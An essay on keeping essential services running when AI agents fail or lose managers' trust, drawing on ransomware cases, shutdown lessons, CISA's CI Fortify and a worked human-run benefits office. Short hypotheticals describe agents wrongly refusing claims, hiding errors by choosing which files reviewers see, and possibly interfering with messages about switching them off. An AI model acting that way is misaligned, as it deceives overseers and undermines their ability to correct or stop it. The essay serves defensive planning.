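The attack on Hydro began around midnight on March 19, 2019. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that it disabled 500 servers and 2,700 personal computers, and that an employee who noticed it followed a written procedure and took the whole company network offline. Workers pulled old manuals out of filing cabinets, and the company called in retired employees who remembered how to run the plants without the new systems.

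Hydro's *potlines*, long rows of cells that produce molten aluminum, have to run 24 hours a day, and the company switched them to manual operation, according to Claims Journal's *Norsk Hydro Ransomware Attack Is 'Severe,' but Common* (2019). If a potline stops for more than a few hours, the metal starts to solidify in the cells, so Hydro could not wait for its computers to be restored. This gives smelters a strong reason to keep manual procedures, and their staff a reason to remember them.

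Havtil, a Norwegian safety regulator, gives another reason why Hydro could continue. The machines that made the metal had no direct connection to the company's shared computer systems, so most factories could keep working after those systems went down. They could not do so indefinitely, because they had lost their customer lists and order books, and after some days a plant needs to know where to ship its aluminum.

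Comparing Hydro's business areas is especially useful because the same attack hit all of them on the same night. According to *2019*, Hydro's own account, four of the areas kept output close to normal with labor-intensive manual procedures. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, had the worst disruption and the largest losses. Extrusion plants press aluminum into shapes such as window frames, often to a particular customer's design, so they probably needed order data every hour, while a smelter makes much the same metal for every buyer. If so, staff could take over by hand where the work was uniform, but their memory and goodwill were not enough where each job needed its own instructions.

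The same explanation may apply to Jaguar Land Rover. The company shut down its internal computer systems after the attack in late August 2025 and suspended production at its three main UK plants, according to CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn*. Its UK plants normally make about 1,000 cars a day, so five weeks without production meant roughly 25,000 cars were not built, assuming a five-day week. A modern car plant has to get the right seats, wiring and engine from many suppliers to each car at the right minute. People with telephones and clipboards could perhaps coordinate this for a few cars a day, but hardly for a thousand. Retired workers who remembered the plants of the 1980s would have known simpler cars with fewer options.

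The attack on Jaguar Land Rover also harmed companies that were not attacked. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* reported that more than 5,000 organizations suffered losses and that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body, estimated the total cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Most of that cost came from lost output at the carmaker and its suppliers, according to DW. The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the suppliers. For a small company that sells most of its parts to one customer, its own maximum tolerable downtime matters more than the customer's, and may be only the few weeks until it runs out of cash.

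Hydro's attack cost the company nearly $71 million, according to Microsoft. The £1.9 billion is the cost to a whole economy, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that manual working saved most of the difference. The comparison is also weak evidence because the two companies make different things and the attacks came six years apart.

Hydro's retired workers could help because the company had changed its methods within their working lives and still had the old equipment and manuals. A company whose AI agents had done the work for many years might have no former workers who know how to do it.

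### How soon the mistakes appeared

In several of these cases, a function that seemed safe to postpone turned out to be essential. Times in the table are measured from the first day of the disruption.

| What stopped | What depended on it | When the problem appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting US consumer prices | A complete record of inflation | Day 1; the data are lost |
| Publishing the US price index | The yearly increase in Social Security | Day 9, when staff came back |
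| Staffing US farm offices | $3 billion in aid | Day 23, when offices reopened |
| Paying airport security officers | Open checkpoints | Day 23 at the worst airport; day 42 for an order to pay |
| Paying air traffic controllers | Normal flight schedules | Day 38, when the FAA cut flights |
| Checking British benefit claims | Correct payments | In the accounts a year later |
| Hydro's order records | Shipping metal to customers | Soon after the attack |

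Only the price collection failed immediately. Several other problems appeared between the second and sixth weeks, and the FAA cut flights after the 30 days that federal continuity plans must cover. A manager who checked the list after a week would have found little wrong. Exercises seldom last more than a day or two, which is probably why they don't reveal such mistakes.

The mistakes all came from judging a function by looking only at the office that performs it. The statistics bureau's staff could see no harm in stopping for a week. The harm was at Social Security, and it depended on a date that its lawyers knew better than the bureau did. Hydro's smelters needed records that belonged to the sales staff. Planners will miss these cases if they ask each office only how long its own work can wait. They can find many of them by asking every office which dates it has to meet in the next three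 months and whose work it needs before then.

Pay is a less obvious case. No planner would have called payroll deferrable, but in a government shutdown the law required it to be deferred, and the plans treated unpaid staff the same as paid staff. Other disruptions can have a milder form of the same effect. When schools close, for example, parents may come to work for two weeks and then stop.

No recall would have revealed the failure of benefit checks, because people don't complain about being paid too much. In functions like benefit checks, audits, inspections and computer security, a lack of complaints is not evidence that deferring the work is safe. The office has to keep checking a small sample itself to notice when the error rate doubles.

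These cases cannot show how often planners get the list wrong, because they are the ones that made news. Agencies furloughed at least 400,000 people in 2025, and most of the work those people left undone attracted no attention. In *The 2025 (FY2026) Government Shutdown*, the Congressional Research Service notes that it could find no authoritative count even of the programs that continued. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a six-week shutdown would permanently cost the economy $11 billion in lost work by furloughed employees, or about $17,000 for each of them. But economists generally value government work by what it costs to produce, so a week of writing speeches counts for as much as a week of inspecting ships if the salaries are the same.

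Even so, a few wrong entries in the plans were enough to delay flights across the country and leave a permanent gap in the inflation record. Planners can allow for such errors with fairly little effort by writing next to each deferred function the next outside deadline that depends on it, the date when someone will review the decision, and the names of the people who would have to come back.

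## Where the method's assumptions fail when the missing workers are AI agents

Continuity planners already have a procedure, *devolution*, for transferring authority over an organization's essential functions from its usual staff to other staff, often in a distant office. FEMA contrasts this with *relocation*, in which the usual staff travel to another site and continue work they already know.

An AI-run organization can do something like relocation by running the same agents in a different data center. That helps after a fire, but not if the supplier has withdrawn the model or managers no longer trust it. In those cases the organization has to hand the work to people, and devolution is the closest existing guide to doing that.

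### Handing work to the people beside the agents

The invented insurer has 12 employees, who oversee agents that do the work of 200 claims clerks. If a clerk can decide five claims a day, the agents decide 1,000 and the 12 employees could decide 60. The table compares FEMA's conditions for devolution with what the insurer might find on the morning its agents stopped.

| FEMA's condition | The insurer's position |
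|---|---|
| Delegations of authority are in place | Mostly met: the agents act for the company, so its managers already have the authority, but they must name who may approve payments |
| The new staff have the knowledge and abilities | Doubtful: some of the 12 have only ever reviewed the agents' work |
| They have the permissions and clearances | Often missing: the accounts that open policy files may belong to the agents |
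| The equipment suits the function | Doubtful: the claims software may have no screens for people to use |
| The same event is unlikely to affect the new site | Doubtful: the 12 people's own office software may run on the same model |
| The new staff take over within 12 hours | Possible for a few claims, if the insurer has prepared |
| They can continue for at least 30 days | Possible at about 6 percent of normal volume |

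The insurer can fix several of these problems with money and some notice, for instance by giving people accounts and building simple screens. The training, exercises and desk guides that FEMA tells agencies to use to prepare receiving staff would also help here. FEMA also allows partial devolution, in which an agency hands over some functions and keeps others. If only the payment agents were at fault, the insurer could put people on payments and leave the other agents running.

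The hardest condition to meet is that the receiving staff know the work. In a federal agency, they are usually officials who do related work every day, while the insurer's 12 people may know about claims mainly from the agents' reports.

### All the agents at once

A continuity plan for an epidemic assumes that a large share of the trained staff will still come to work. The benefits office still had 240 people when 40 percent of its staff were away. But agents that run on a single model are likely to be all present or all missing.

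Suppose each of 200 clerks has a 1 percent chance of being absent on a given day, independently of the others. On average two are absent, and the chance that all 200 are absent is 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰. Now suppose 200 agents share one model that has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. The average number missing is still two, but all 200 are missing on one day in 100 and none are missing on the rest. A manager who looked only at average availability would see no difference between the two workforces.

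Planning for absence rates of 20, 40 and 60 percent therefore makes little sense for the agents, and neither does training extra substitutes that run on the same model. Only people count toward the coverage ratio. This makes one part of the planning easier than for an epidemic, because the insurer knows roughly how many people it will have. Allowing for holidays and illness, perhaps ten of the 12 will be at work, however bad the failure is.

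### People who have not done the work

If an insurer hands its claims to agents and keeps 12 people, those people are probably former clerks at first. If 15 percent of them leave each year and their replacements have never decided a claim, about five people who have decided claims will remain after five years, and about two after ten. Those two will not have decided a claim in a decade, and the policies will have changed.

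Working beside agents teaches people different skills. In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, Wang and Liu (2026) describe software teams in which agents write and test the code, while people increasingly decide what the software should do, check the evidence that it works and accept the remaining risk. Someone could do this work well without being able to write the code.

Wang and Liu use the term *takeoverability* for whether a new person can take over responsibility for a system. In their running example, an online order system originally marks every abandoned order as "cancelled." Agents then add a separate status, "expired," for orders that close because the customer did not pay in time. Someone who takes over the system can see the new status on the screen, but they also need to know what should happen if a payment arrives after an order has expired, and how to treat old orders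 whose records do not give the reason for closing. If the agents settled those questions and nobody wrote down why, the new person has to work out the answers again while customers wait.

The same problem affects the continuity plan, because the people who do the work are supposed to describe the steps of the work. At the insurer, the agents may be the only ones who know all the steps, so a busy manager will be tempted to have them write the description.

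A continuity plan written by the agents could be accurate and still be useless to a person. An agent might compare each claim with 10,000 earlier ones in a few seconds. People would need a shorter procedure, perhaps a telephone call and three questions, but the agents have never worked that way and would be guessing at what a person could manage. Managers who switched the agents off because they no longer trusted them would also have reason to doubt the plan.

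The time limits are much less affected, since they depend on how long customers can wait. Managers can therefore keep the impact analysis, but people have to write the procedures and try to work from them.

### A disruption that may not end

Deferring work makes sense if the usual workers will come back. When the missing workers are AI agents, deferral can do much less or much more harm than it does with people, depending on whether the agents return.

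If the insurer's agents are unavailable for 20 working days and the 12 people decide 60 claims a day, 18,800 claims will be waiting when the agents return. Two hundred human clerks working 10 percent longer hours would need 188 working days to clear them. But Wang and Liu point out that an organization can add agents far faster than it can recruit and train people. With twice as many agents as usual, the insurer could clear the backlog in 19 working days, provided that people did not have to approve every decision. It could therefore defer more work than a human-staffed office, as long as the people waiting could tolerate the delay.

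If the agents never return, the backlog keeps growing until the insurer replaces them. If it has already tested another supplier's model, it might switch to that model in days or weeks. Otherwise it has to rebuild a human workforce.

The experience of several companies that have taken work back from AI gives some idea of how long that takes. In February 2024, the payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, which was about two-thirds of its customer service chats and the work of 700 full-time employees. A little over a year later, its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting in customer service had gone too far, and Klarna began a trial of hiring remote staff so that customers could always reach a person. These details come from 字母榜's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), a Chinese article on regret over AI layoffs.

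Ford had let experienced engineers go and given vehicle quality checks to automated systems. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ford put 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees, back on quality work. A Ford vice president said the company had mistakenly thought AI and design requirements would be enough to make a good product. That same week, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality. If the engineers returned only in June, their work can't explain much of that result, because the cars in the survey were already on the road.

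Surveys suggest that such reversals are common, but their estimates vary. Careerminds, a company that helps laid-off workers find jobs, surveyed 600 human resources staff in February 2026. According to 字母榜, 36 percent of companies that had made AI layoffs had refilled more than half of the lost jobs, and another 33 percent had refilled between a quarter and a half. Illingworth reports that 32 percent of US managers have rehired for a job they cut for AI. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision.

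These cases suggest that people can take work back, but they are less encouraging about how quickly. More than half of the companies in the Careerminds survey began rehiring within six months. That is far too slow for a function with a limit of three days, though it may be quick for a change of strategy. The companies could also afford to wait because the AI kept running while they recruited, and many of the people they had laid off still remembered the job.

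Those conditions may not last. Klarna's reversal involved a chatbot from 2024, and today's agents can do much more of the work without help. Companies will probably have less reason to bring people back, so fewer companies will have experienced staff when they lose their agents.

### Partners that use the same models

On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at the same time. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to fail at once.

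The companies gave different explanations, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI reported a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time and said it had put a fix in place by about 8:17, but it later recorded another period of errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem whose effects had ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, had an outage at its computing center in Memphis, Tennessee, and some of its services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. It apologized to its unnamed "impacted compute partners," apparently other companies that use the center.

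CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the outages were a coincidence or were caused by a hidden shared dependency, and nobody has confirmed a common cause.

Most organizations could have waited for the services to return. Even the benefits office's hardship payments can stop for 12 hours before the office misses its target. The outages matter more as a warning about relying on a second supplier.

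Suppose two suppliers are each unavailable 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, they are down together for only about 13 minutes a year. If a fifth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cause they share, such as a computing center they both use, they are down together for about nine hours a year, 40 times as long. An organization can't tell which case it is in from the suppliers' separate reliability figures, so it has to ask each supplier where its models run.

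A shared failure would also affect the organizations that a continuity plan counts on for help. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. At a smaller scale, the insurer's 12 people might approve an emergency payment and then find that the bank's payment desk and the hotel that takes in homeless families are waiting for their own agents to return. Planners therefore need to know which of their partners use the same model, and what those partners can still do without it.

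### Agents that still run but are no longer trusted

A simple outage stops the work but leaves existing records intact. If managers switch off agents they no longer trust, they also have to doubt the claim files, payment lists and letters those agents produced, and they may not know how far back to go.

Suppose a reviewer at the insurer finds that the agents have been refusing valid claims, perhaps for the past 60 working days. The agents have decided 60,000 claims in that time. If each of the 12 people can check 20 decisions a day, checking them all would take 250 working days, and nobody would be free to handle new claims.

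A random sample is much quicker. The 12 people can check 300 decisions in a little over a day. If at least 1 percent of the 60,000 decisions were wrong, the chance of the sample containing no errors would be at most about 5 percent. If they find 15 errors, the overall error rate is probably around 5 percent, and they can start looking for what the wrong decisions have in common.

But sampling works only if reviewers can recognize a wrong decision from the file. If a fault or an intruder has also changed the evidence, a wrong decision may look right, and staff will have to call customers to check what they reported. People also have to draw the sample themselves, because agents could hide the problem by choosing which files to show.

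Backups raise a similar difficulty. After an outage, the newest copy of the records is the best one. When managers doubt the agents, the newest copy may contain all the agents' errors, and a copy from before the trouble started will lack every claim made since. The insurer needs copies of several ages, including some that the agents cannot alter.

If agents sort the company's email and arrange its meetings, a manager also can't be sure that a message about switching the agents off will arrive promptly and unchanged. The people involved need a way to reach each other without the agents, such as a printed list of phone numbers.

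All this takes staff away from claims. In an outage, the 12 people have no agents to oversee, so they can all work on claims and decide 60 a day. If managers distrust the agents, some people have to investigate. If four do, the remaining eight can decide only 40 claims a day.

Managers also have to make the decision to switch the agents off, often before they know whether the suspicion is right. Let *p* be the chance that it is right, *H* the harm from leaving faulty agents on for a week, and *C* the cost of switching them off for that week. On average, switching them off does less harm if

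p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

Suppose managers suspect that their AI agents are faulty. Faulty agents would do $20 million of harm if left running, and stopping all work would cost $10 million. Switching the agents off is worthwhile only if the suspicion is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If people could handle the urgent claims and reduce the cost of stopping to $4 million, the threshold would fall to 20 percent. Even a small human-run core can be worth having, because it lets managers act on weaker evidence.

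### CI Fortify: disconnecting on purpose

The nearest precedent for switching off something that still works comes from critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. On May 5, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced CI Fortify, a program to prepare operators to disconnect their vital systems during a crisis and keep essential services going. It concerns *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. In DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026), a CISA official explains that the program is about what to do when cybersecurity fails.

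CISA's non-binding guidance tells operators to assume that telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and that intruders already have some access to the control systems. Cybersecurity Dive reported that operators should be able to run in isolation "for weeks to months." According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's "CI Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), operators first identify the customers who cannot do without the service, such as military bases, and set a minimum level of supply for them. They then work out which equipment they need to meet that level, and plan to run it without supplier support, remote monitoring or cloud software. CISA also wants them to practice replacing damaged systems and switching to manual operation.

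CISA modeled the program on Australian advice that sets a more definite target. In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, asks operators to be able to isolate their vital systems for three months. It warns that automated work crossing the isolation boundary will probably have to be done by hand, and that an operator's staffing may limit how much it can isolate. It also tells operators to keep tested backups offline, since intruders may have tampered with the ordinary ones.

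The 2021 Colonial Pipeline shutdown, one of the agency's examples, shows what can happen without such preparation. After a breach of its office computers, the operator shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States as a precaution, and parts of the East Coast were short of fuel for a week.

On July 28, 2026, CISA (2026) announced more detailed guidance, published jointly with the Australian agency, the FBI and other partners. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) describes how an imaginary electricity company might disconnect in five stages. The company first cuts off remote workers, then remote access from its own premises, then all links between its control systems and its other networks. Next it drops the less important links to other power companies, and finally it isolates its vital systems completely. Operators are supposed to decide in advance what will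 trigger each stage, keep a paper copy of the plan, and test the isolation of all vital systems, because a partial test may not reveal every dependency.

Days later, after hackers attacked water systems in Minnesota, CISA urged water utilities to disconnect exposed systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*).

The insurer could borrow the idea of stages. It might first stop the agents from changing their own instructions, then require a person to approve every payment, then let the agents read files but not alter them, and finally switch them off. The middle stages also need staff. If the agents prepared 1,000 payments a day and each approval took two minutes, approvals would occupy four or five of the 12 people full time.

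The two cases differ in what remains after the disconnection. An isolated power station loses its connections but keeps its turbines, its control system and operators who worked there the day before, whereas an insurer that switches off its agents loses nearly all its workers. A utility also knows which cables cross the boundary, while an insurer's agents may have written to every file in the company. Rebuilding a system from a clean backup can remove an intruder's changes, but it doesn't train staff to decide claims.

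Even utilities have not shown that they can do what CISA asks. CISA treats isolation as a goal for the next few years, and in May it had only just begun pilot assessments. The joint guidance warns that operators will compete for suppliers, fuel and specialist help in a crisis. Insurers would similarly compete for the same temporary staff and retired clerks after a widespread loss of AI.

### Are people a realistic fallback?

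Some people think organizations should keep human experts and practice switching to manual work. CISA advises this for control systems, and Ford's return to experienced engineers supports the broader case for keeping expertise. Sienicki and Sienicki give a reason beyond preparing for emergencies. They argue that handing work to AI does not by itself mean a permanent loss of human control, because people may keep the right to decide and the option of replacing the system. An organization whose staff could not manage for a week without its agents would have that right but little practical ability to use it.

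The argument against a human fallback is that agents work at a volume and speed people can't approach. Wang and Liu don't make that argument, but their account of how quickly agents multiply shows why the gap may keep widening. Illingworth mentions that IBM's human resources agent answers 94 percent of queries. If it stopped and all queries took equally long, the people who handle the other 6 percent would have nearly 17 times as much work.

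Under a continuity plan, people only have to reach the minimum service level, so the volume objection is weaker than it would be if they had to match the agents. If 3 percent of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims are urgent, six people can decide all 30. The 12 people can therefore run the urgent work even if a third are away.

For other functions, the objection is decisive. Suppose a bank's agents check one million card payments a day for fraud, and a person would need two minutes for each. The bank would need more than 4,000 people working eight-hour days, and customers would still have to wait at the checkout while someone reviewed their payment. No reasonable number of retained experts could do this work, so the bank would have to use simpler automation or stop some payments.

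So the answer depends on the function, and planners can get a first estimate by multiplying the number of cases that cannot wait by the time a person needs for each. That estimate assumes that the people are competent, and staying competent takes some of their time, though perhaps not very much. If each of the insurer's 12 people decided claims by hand for one day a month, they would spend about 5 percent of their time on it and together decide 60 of the month's roughly 21,000 claims. One day a month may be too little for difficult claims, and the insurer would have to try it to find out.

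Retaining the experts may be harder than keeping their skills in practice. According to 字母榜, the pay software company Syndio laid off staff in May 2026 to become leaner for the age of AI. Its chief executive expected the remaining staff to stay because jobs were scarce, but over the next few months some of the people the company most wanted to keep resigned. By August it was hiring again, and it rehired a labor economist it had laid off in May. An insurer that goes from 200 clerks to 12 people could easily lose three or four of the 12 in the same way, which would remove a quarter or more of its human capacity.

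## Drawing up a human-run core: a worked example

Suppose the benefits office gives its operating work to AI agents and keeps 40 of its 400 people. Its functions and number of claimants stay the same, and the figures are still invented. The office needed up to 174 people to maintain its minimum service levels during a 30-day disruption. If the agents stop, its coverage ratio is 40 ÷ 174, or 23 percent. If the agents had also let it take on ten times the caseload without hiring anyone, it would need 1,740 people, and the ratio would be 2.3 percent.

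A ranked list cannot close a gap of that size. Managers who worked down their list would start with hardship payments, which need 45 people. All 40 staff would go there, leaving nobody to send the regular payments, which most households can do without for only three days. Changing the order doesn't help, because regular payments alone would also take all 40. The office has to find much less labor-intensive ways of getting money to people.

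### The steps in order

Most of the steps for drawing up a human-run core come from the FEMA and ISO methods. The main differences are that authority and records come before any service, and that planners redesign services when they run out of people.

1. List what the organization owes to people outside it.
2. Secure the functions by which people make decisions, hold authority and keep records they can trust.
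3. Add the functions that protect life, then payments, then other legal duties.
4. Set a minimum service level for each function.
5. Count the people each function needs, and compare the total with the people available.
6. Redesign or drop whatever does not fit, and count again.
7. Write down what the organization will give up next if it has even fewer people, and who may order it.

A list of everything the agents do is a poor starting point. At the benefits office, that list might have thousands of entries, such as sorting attachments, comparing bank records and checking other agents' calculations. Many of those tasks exist only because agents do the work, and a planner who tried to find a person for each one would never finish.

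UK banks and insurers already have to start with their important services to users outside the firm. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises their financial soundness, asks each firm for a relatively short list of these services in its statement *Operational resilience impact tolerances for important business services*.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) applies the same order to AI. A firm first names its important services, then looks for every AI component each one relies on. Some components are hard to find because they came inside purchased software or because a project team added them without telling the people who keep the register.

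The benefits office's list has four entries: regular payments on the due date, emergency money within a day, decisions on claims, and decisions on appeals. Fraud investigation and statistics serve the public too, but both can wait longer than 30 days.

### Authority and records before services

Caseworkers need records they can trust to pay the right people, and they can't pay anyone unless someone is entitled to approve the payment. These functions therefore come second, ahead of the services themselves, much as lawful government comes first among the National Essential Functions.

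Wang and Liu provide a useful checklist for authority. A person who takes over a system should be able to find out its current state, get the necessary permissions, stop high-risk agents and restore service. If all of an office's payment accounts belonged to agents, the person taking over would not be able to get the necessary permissions, no matter how senior they were.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on how to halt AI systems, recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records where agents cannot reach them, and test whether they can restore the records from those copies. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that when a firm cannot vouch for its data, continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it. For example, a benefits office that kept paying from a corrupted file could send thousands of families' rent to the wrong accounts.

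Under this order, the benefits office will assign 14 of its 40 people to decisions, records and systems, though all 14 could have been answering requests for food money. These posts are justified only if there are few of them and the payments would stop if any one were left empty.

### Fitting the work to 40 people

The next table compares the earlier plan, in which people ran the office at its minimum service levels, with a human-run core for 40 people.

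| Function | Earlier plan | Human-run core | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision post | – | 5 | One person on duty at all hours |
| Senior official | – | 1 | Takes the decisions that the duty officer may not |
| Records and systems | 30 | 8 | Keep only the payment system and the trusted records running |
| Regular payments | 40 | 4 | Repeat each claimant's last verified payment |
| Hardship payments | 45 | 20 | Pay a flat sum after a short check |
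| New claims | 51 | 0 | Stop; urgent applicants can ask for hardship payments |
| Appeals | 8 | 0 | Stop for up to 30 days |
| Total | 174 | 38 | Two people in reserve |

Covering the decision post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Rounding up to five leaves about 16 percent of their time for leave and illness.

Four people can repeat the regular payments because ordinary software does most of the processing. The staff load a stored payment file, compare its total with earlier months, correct obvious errors and send it to the bank. The number of staff needed hardly depends on the number of claimants.

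Assigning eight people to records and systems is optimistic, since the earlier plan needed 30 for support. Eight might be enough if the core uses only a few simple systems, but the office would have to confirm that its agents had not also been maintaining those systems.

The hardship desk is the most difficult part. If a normal decision takes 20 minutes and a caseworker spends 450 minutes a day on decisions, the earlier plan's 45 caseworkers could decide about 1,000 requests a day, roughly the demand the office expects. Twenty caseworkers working the same way could decide only 450, so more than half of the people with no money for food or heating would wait longer than the one-day limit. To decide all 1,000, the 20 caseworkers would have to finish each request in nine minutes.

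They could save time by paying everyone the same amount and checking only who each applicant is and whether they have other money. They could also pay for two weeks at a time instead of one, so somebody who needs help for a month applies twice instead of four times. Both changes mean paying more people who don't qualify. Suspending checks proved expensive in Britain in 2020, so the office should set a date for resuming them.

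The most important assumption is that a decision takes nine minutes on average. If it took 12, the desk would need 27 people and the whole core 45. Even with both reserves helping, the average can't go above 9.9 minutes. The office has more room for error with the regular payments team, which could grow from four people to six before it used up the reserve.

Ordinary absence could also use up the reserve. If a tenth of the 40 people were on holiday or ill, 36 would remain, two fewer than the core requires.

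### Two ways the hardship desk could fill up

If the agents have stopped but are still trusted, the last verified payment is last month's. If managers no longer trust the agents, they have to go back to the newest file that people have checked. Suppose that file is 60 working days old and the office approves 100 new claims every working day. Some 6,000 claimants would be missing from the file. If they all went to the hardship desk in the first week, the desk would receive 11,000 requests instead of 5,000.

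People could prevent most of this by checking a sample of payments every week and storing a copy of the file. Then at most 500 claimants would be missing, and the two reserves could deal with them in a week. The check would save the work of 22 caseworkers in that first week.

Stopping new claims also sends people to the desk, but more slowly. Suppose 170 people apply each working day, and 51 of them have urgent claims. By day 30, about 580 urgent applicants have waited longer than the 14-day limit. If each asks for one hardship payment a week, the desk receives about 117 extra requests a day, slightly more than the two people in reserve can handle. Paying for two weeks at a time would halve the extra work. Even so, this core lasts about a month. If the agents were still off after that, the office would need more staff to restart claims and appeals.

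### Ten times the caseload

With ten times as many claimants, the hardship desk would receive 10,000 requests a day and need 200 people. The other 18 posts would change little. If all 22 remaining people worked at the desk, they would have about one minute for each request, and the core would fail.

It would fail much sooner, because a 10 percent increase in hardship requests is enough to use up the reserve. An office staffed by people usually has to hire as it grows, so its emergency capacity grows too. An AI-run office can double its caseload in a year with the same 40 people, and nothing in its daily work would show that they could no longer run the core. Managers should therefore write down the largest caseload the core can support and recalculate before the office exceeds it.

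One remedy is simpler automation. Shelby classifies AI dependencies by how easily a firm could manage without them. A *substitutable* AI component has a replacement that the firm could adopt in reasonable time. Without a *degradable* one, the firm can still provide a reduced service, using a manual process or a program with fixed rules, for example. Losing an *irreducible* one stops the service. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces its rule-based program for monitoring transactions with an AI model. If the firm then scraps the old program, the AI becomes irreducible. Keeping the old rules up to date would give the firm a fallback.

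The large benefits office could write a short program that pays a flat sum, once every two weeks, to anyone in the trusted file who asks for it. If the program handled 90 percent of the 10,000 requests, staff would have 1,000 left to decide, which is what 20 people can manage. A person could read and test a program that simple, but the office would have to accept more wrong payments. It would also have to run the program without help from the agents that the program replaces.

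### What to give up next, and who decides

The last step is to decide what the office gives up if things get worse. Its managers might agree on this order:

| Situation | What the office gives up | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents stop, or people switch them off | New claims, appeals, fraud investigation and statistics | Duty officer |
| Hardship requests wait more than half a day | The question about other money, for people in the trusted file | Duty officer |
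| Fewer than 36 people are at work | Night cover at the decision post; officers stay on call | Senior official |
| Fewer than 25 people are at work | Individual hardship decisions; everyone who asks gets the flat sum, up to a spending limit | Senior official, with the ministry's agreement |

In the first row, the office postpones work that statutes require, so it needs the ministry's legal permission in advance. A duty officer who has to stop a faulty system at 3 a.m. can't be expected to find a minister and a lawyer first.

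Any duty officer should be able to switch the agents off, but only the senior official should be able to turn them back on. If the core works, stopping for a few hours does limited harm, while restarting faulty agents could repeat the original damage. The restart also needs rules. Perez found that none of the forty surveyed AI laws and policies specifies who may authorize a return to service, or on what evidence. Perez proposes that each government emergency order give its reasons, expire after a short time unless the authority renews it, and state the conditions for resuming. The office could use the same rules for its own decisions.

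Perez also warns that a system that obeys anyone who plausibly asks it to stop is easy to hijack. Someone who imitated the duty officer's voice could halt every payment with one phone call. Staff should confirm the order by calling the officer back at the number on the printed list.

The plan also depends heavily on one senior official, who will sometimes be asleep or ill. Wang and Liu treat such an absence as a separate problem from a permanent handover. The test is whether the system can continue safely, reduce its own activity or wait in a controlled state until the responsible person returns. The benefits office could name a deputy and let the duty officer spend up to a fixed amount without approval.

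### A proposed duty of minimum service

The office's coverage ratio has risen from 23 percent to 40 ÷ 38, or 105 percent, without any hiring, because the new plan needs 136 fewer people than the old one. Some of that reduction comes from better design, but 59 of the 136 are no longer needed because managers stopped new claims and appeals. Managers can always raise the ratio by lowering the minimum, so someone else needs a say in setting it.

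Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a legal duty to keep essential services going when their AI is interrupted. They would have to provide a defined minimum, such as enough to triage patients, authorize payments or maintain the water supply, but would not have to restore normal service. Separate rules for each sector would set that minimum, because an interruption does more harm in some sectors than in others.

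An interruption in June 2026 was long enough to test such a minimum. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore the public one worldwide until July 1. Customers could use other models, but an office whose agents worked only with the public model would have exceeded its time limits for hardship payments, regular payments and new claims.

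According to Perez, neither existing continuity law nor the new AI laws impose the proposed duty. The article cites US rules for health data, the power grid and banks, which cover emergency operations, incident response and recovery but don't require an organization to be able to deliver its service without AI. The EU's AI Act mentions backup plans only as something a system may have. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring a move to backup systems.

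That finding is narrower than it first appears, because some laws set a minimum without mentioning AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority tells firms to set their limits on disruption regardless of its cause, and to stay within them whether or not they use outside suppliers. A bank that could not make payments after losing its AI supplier would struggle to argue that the rules did not apply. Shelby thinks the UK rules clearly cover AI, and that the problem is firms that assess a model for fairness and accuracy without asking what happens if it disappears. The regulator leaves one gap, since it accepts that rapid technological change may be a reason for a firm to miss its limit temporarily.

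A duty that applies whatever the cause of a disruption seems better than one that covers only AI failures. Customers who cannot get their money don't care whether an AI agent or a flood is responsible, and the bank would not have to prove the cause before starting its plan. The law would still need to explicitly require firms to plan for losing every AI system at once. It should also allow them to suspend a service whose data they cannot trust.

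Perez would have the supervising authority keep a similar plan for itself, so that it could still act without the AI systems it might order others to stop. Governments would need a way to check whether they could do that. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose rating each government capability against a wide range of scenarios instead of preparing for whichever risk looks most likely, because experts disagree enormously about when AI risks will arrive. The method suits a question like whether a regulator could reach every bank by telephone in a day, because the answer doesn't depend on predicting what went wrong.

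### What the duty would cost

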